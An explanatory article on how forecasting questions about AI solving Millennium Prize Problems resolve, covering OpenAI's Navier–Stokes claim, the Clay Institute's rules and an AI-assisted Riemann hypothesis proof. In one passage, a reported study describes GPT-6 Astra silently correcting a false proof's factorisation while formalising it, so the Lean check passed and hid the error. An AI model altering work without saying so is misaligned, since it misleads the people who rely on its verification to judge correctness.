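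If the private drafts turned out to have been in the training data, it wouldn't matter under most of the wordings, because every model learns from human mathematics. Manifold's rules, however, let people curate "public training data", and private drafts aren't public, so a strict resolver could reject the proof on that ground alone.

### Doubts about the proof

OpenAI released a written paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours. A successful check makes a logical error very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

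The code also doesn't have to follow the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed. Anyone who saw only that the code passed might have concluded that the false proof was sound.

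Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one step, the paper bounds a function's derivatives (its rates of change) using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. They say the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

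So the theorem is better supported than the paper. According to the November *Hindustan Times* report "OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up", Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians were still trying to understand the written proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation will be "deliberately unhurried". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The update acknowledges that the institute wrote its rules before formal verification was so powerful, but says their principles still hold. Those principles require a proof to be correct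 and broadly accepted on the basis of understanding, so a Lean proof that nobody can follow wouldn't be enough.

### The claim under each wording

The last row of this table adds the working definition, with a Lean proof as the standard of success.

| Wording | Does the proof count, as of December 2026? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 | No | Clay's rules require two years between publication and acceptance |
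| LEAP, by 2030 or 2040 | Undecided | Clay hasn't accepted the proof |
| Metaculus, "operating independently" | Undecided | OpenAI released the proof itself, and the question requires a peer-reviewed journal |
| Metaculus, "next" | Undecided | The title doesn't say who decides that a problem is solved |
| Manifold | Undecided | The question requires a peer-reviewed paper or Clay's acceptance |
| Working definition with a Lean proof | Yes, if nobody helped during the run | The code passed Lean's check |

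If every mathematician agreed tomorrow that the paper was correct, most of these answers would stay the same, because the remaining doubts are about the definition. LEAP's answer for 2027 would still be no, and the "operating independently" question would still require journal publication. Manifold's resolver would still have to find out whether OpenAI's mathematicians had contributed ideas. Only the "next" question might resolve immediately.

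One of them is whether OpenAI solved the right problem. In OpenAI's example, an outside force pushes the fluid. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, writes that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a proof of that version on 20 November, though they hadn't yet released a calculation that the proof depends on. Clay's statements C and D allow a force, so the objection shouldn't change the answer to a forecasting question that relies on Clay's description, though it is reasonable as a judgment of mathematical importance.

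Deciding who deserves credit could cause more trouble. Clay may include other mathematicians in a prize if the solution depended crucially on insights from their earlier work. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme the user credits for the success. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. LEAP's question could still resolve as yes if Clay honoured only people, because it counts AI-assisted solutions. Whoever resolves the "next" question would have to decide whether a problem had been "solved by AI" if the prize went to two mathematicians.

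Others think it is already settled who solved the problem. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* quotes the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who told a conference a week after the announcement, "AI has solved a Millennium [Prize] Problem". Tsimerman works for OpenAI, but he could be right. He was talking about what the system had done, while most of the formal questions, none of which has resolved as yes, also depend on what journals or the Clay Institute have done since.

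These slow requirements help prevent a question from resolving on a proof that almost nobody has read. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another prize problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered what to do with it. If a question resolved on a company's announcement, that proof could have counted.

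### Solving or assisting

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a better test of the difference between solving and assisting. On the same day as the new Navier–Stokes claim, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

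If the proof is right, it fits LEAP's idea of substantial assistance well. It almost certainly doesn't count under the "operating independently" question, because a mathematician was steering Claude. It fails Manifold's test too, because choosing the approach is a mathematical insight. But someone who only wanted to know whether AI could do the hardest parts of a famous proof would probably count it.

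LEAP's "or" means that nobody has to decide whether AI solved the problem or only assisted. The requirement that AI's contribution "likely could not have been produced without the AI" is harder to apply. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a rival 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. If his proof is also correct, people could evidently have proved the theorem without AI. But LEAP's test concerns AI's part of a particular solution, so if Claude's steps are very different from Masullo's, the five mathematicians could still agree that nobody would have found Claude's steps without AI.

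Masullo's draft could also make the answer to the "next" question no. If the order depends on when Clay accepts each proof, and Clay accepts his before OpenAI's, people will have solved the next problem.

### Forecasters after September

OpenAI's announcement didn't persuade forecasters that another problem would be solved soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any additional prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave low odds on the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In November 2025, the median forecast for a solution among 21 Metaculus forecasters was December 2059.

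Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain that it was correct.

Even so, it isn't clear that the superforecasters' 10% was too low. Under Clay's rules, no proof announced that autumn could count before late 2028, so a forecaster applying them should have answered close to zero. The superforecasters presumably had a looser standard in mind, such as a proof that experts believed. By that standard, the event they thought unlikely had probably happened more than a month before the deadline.
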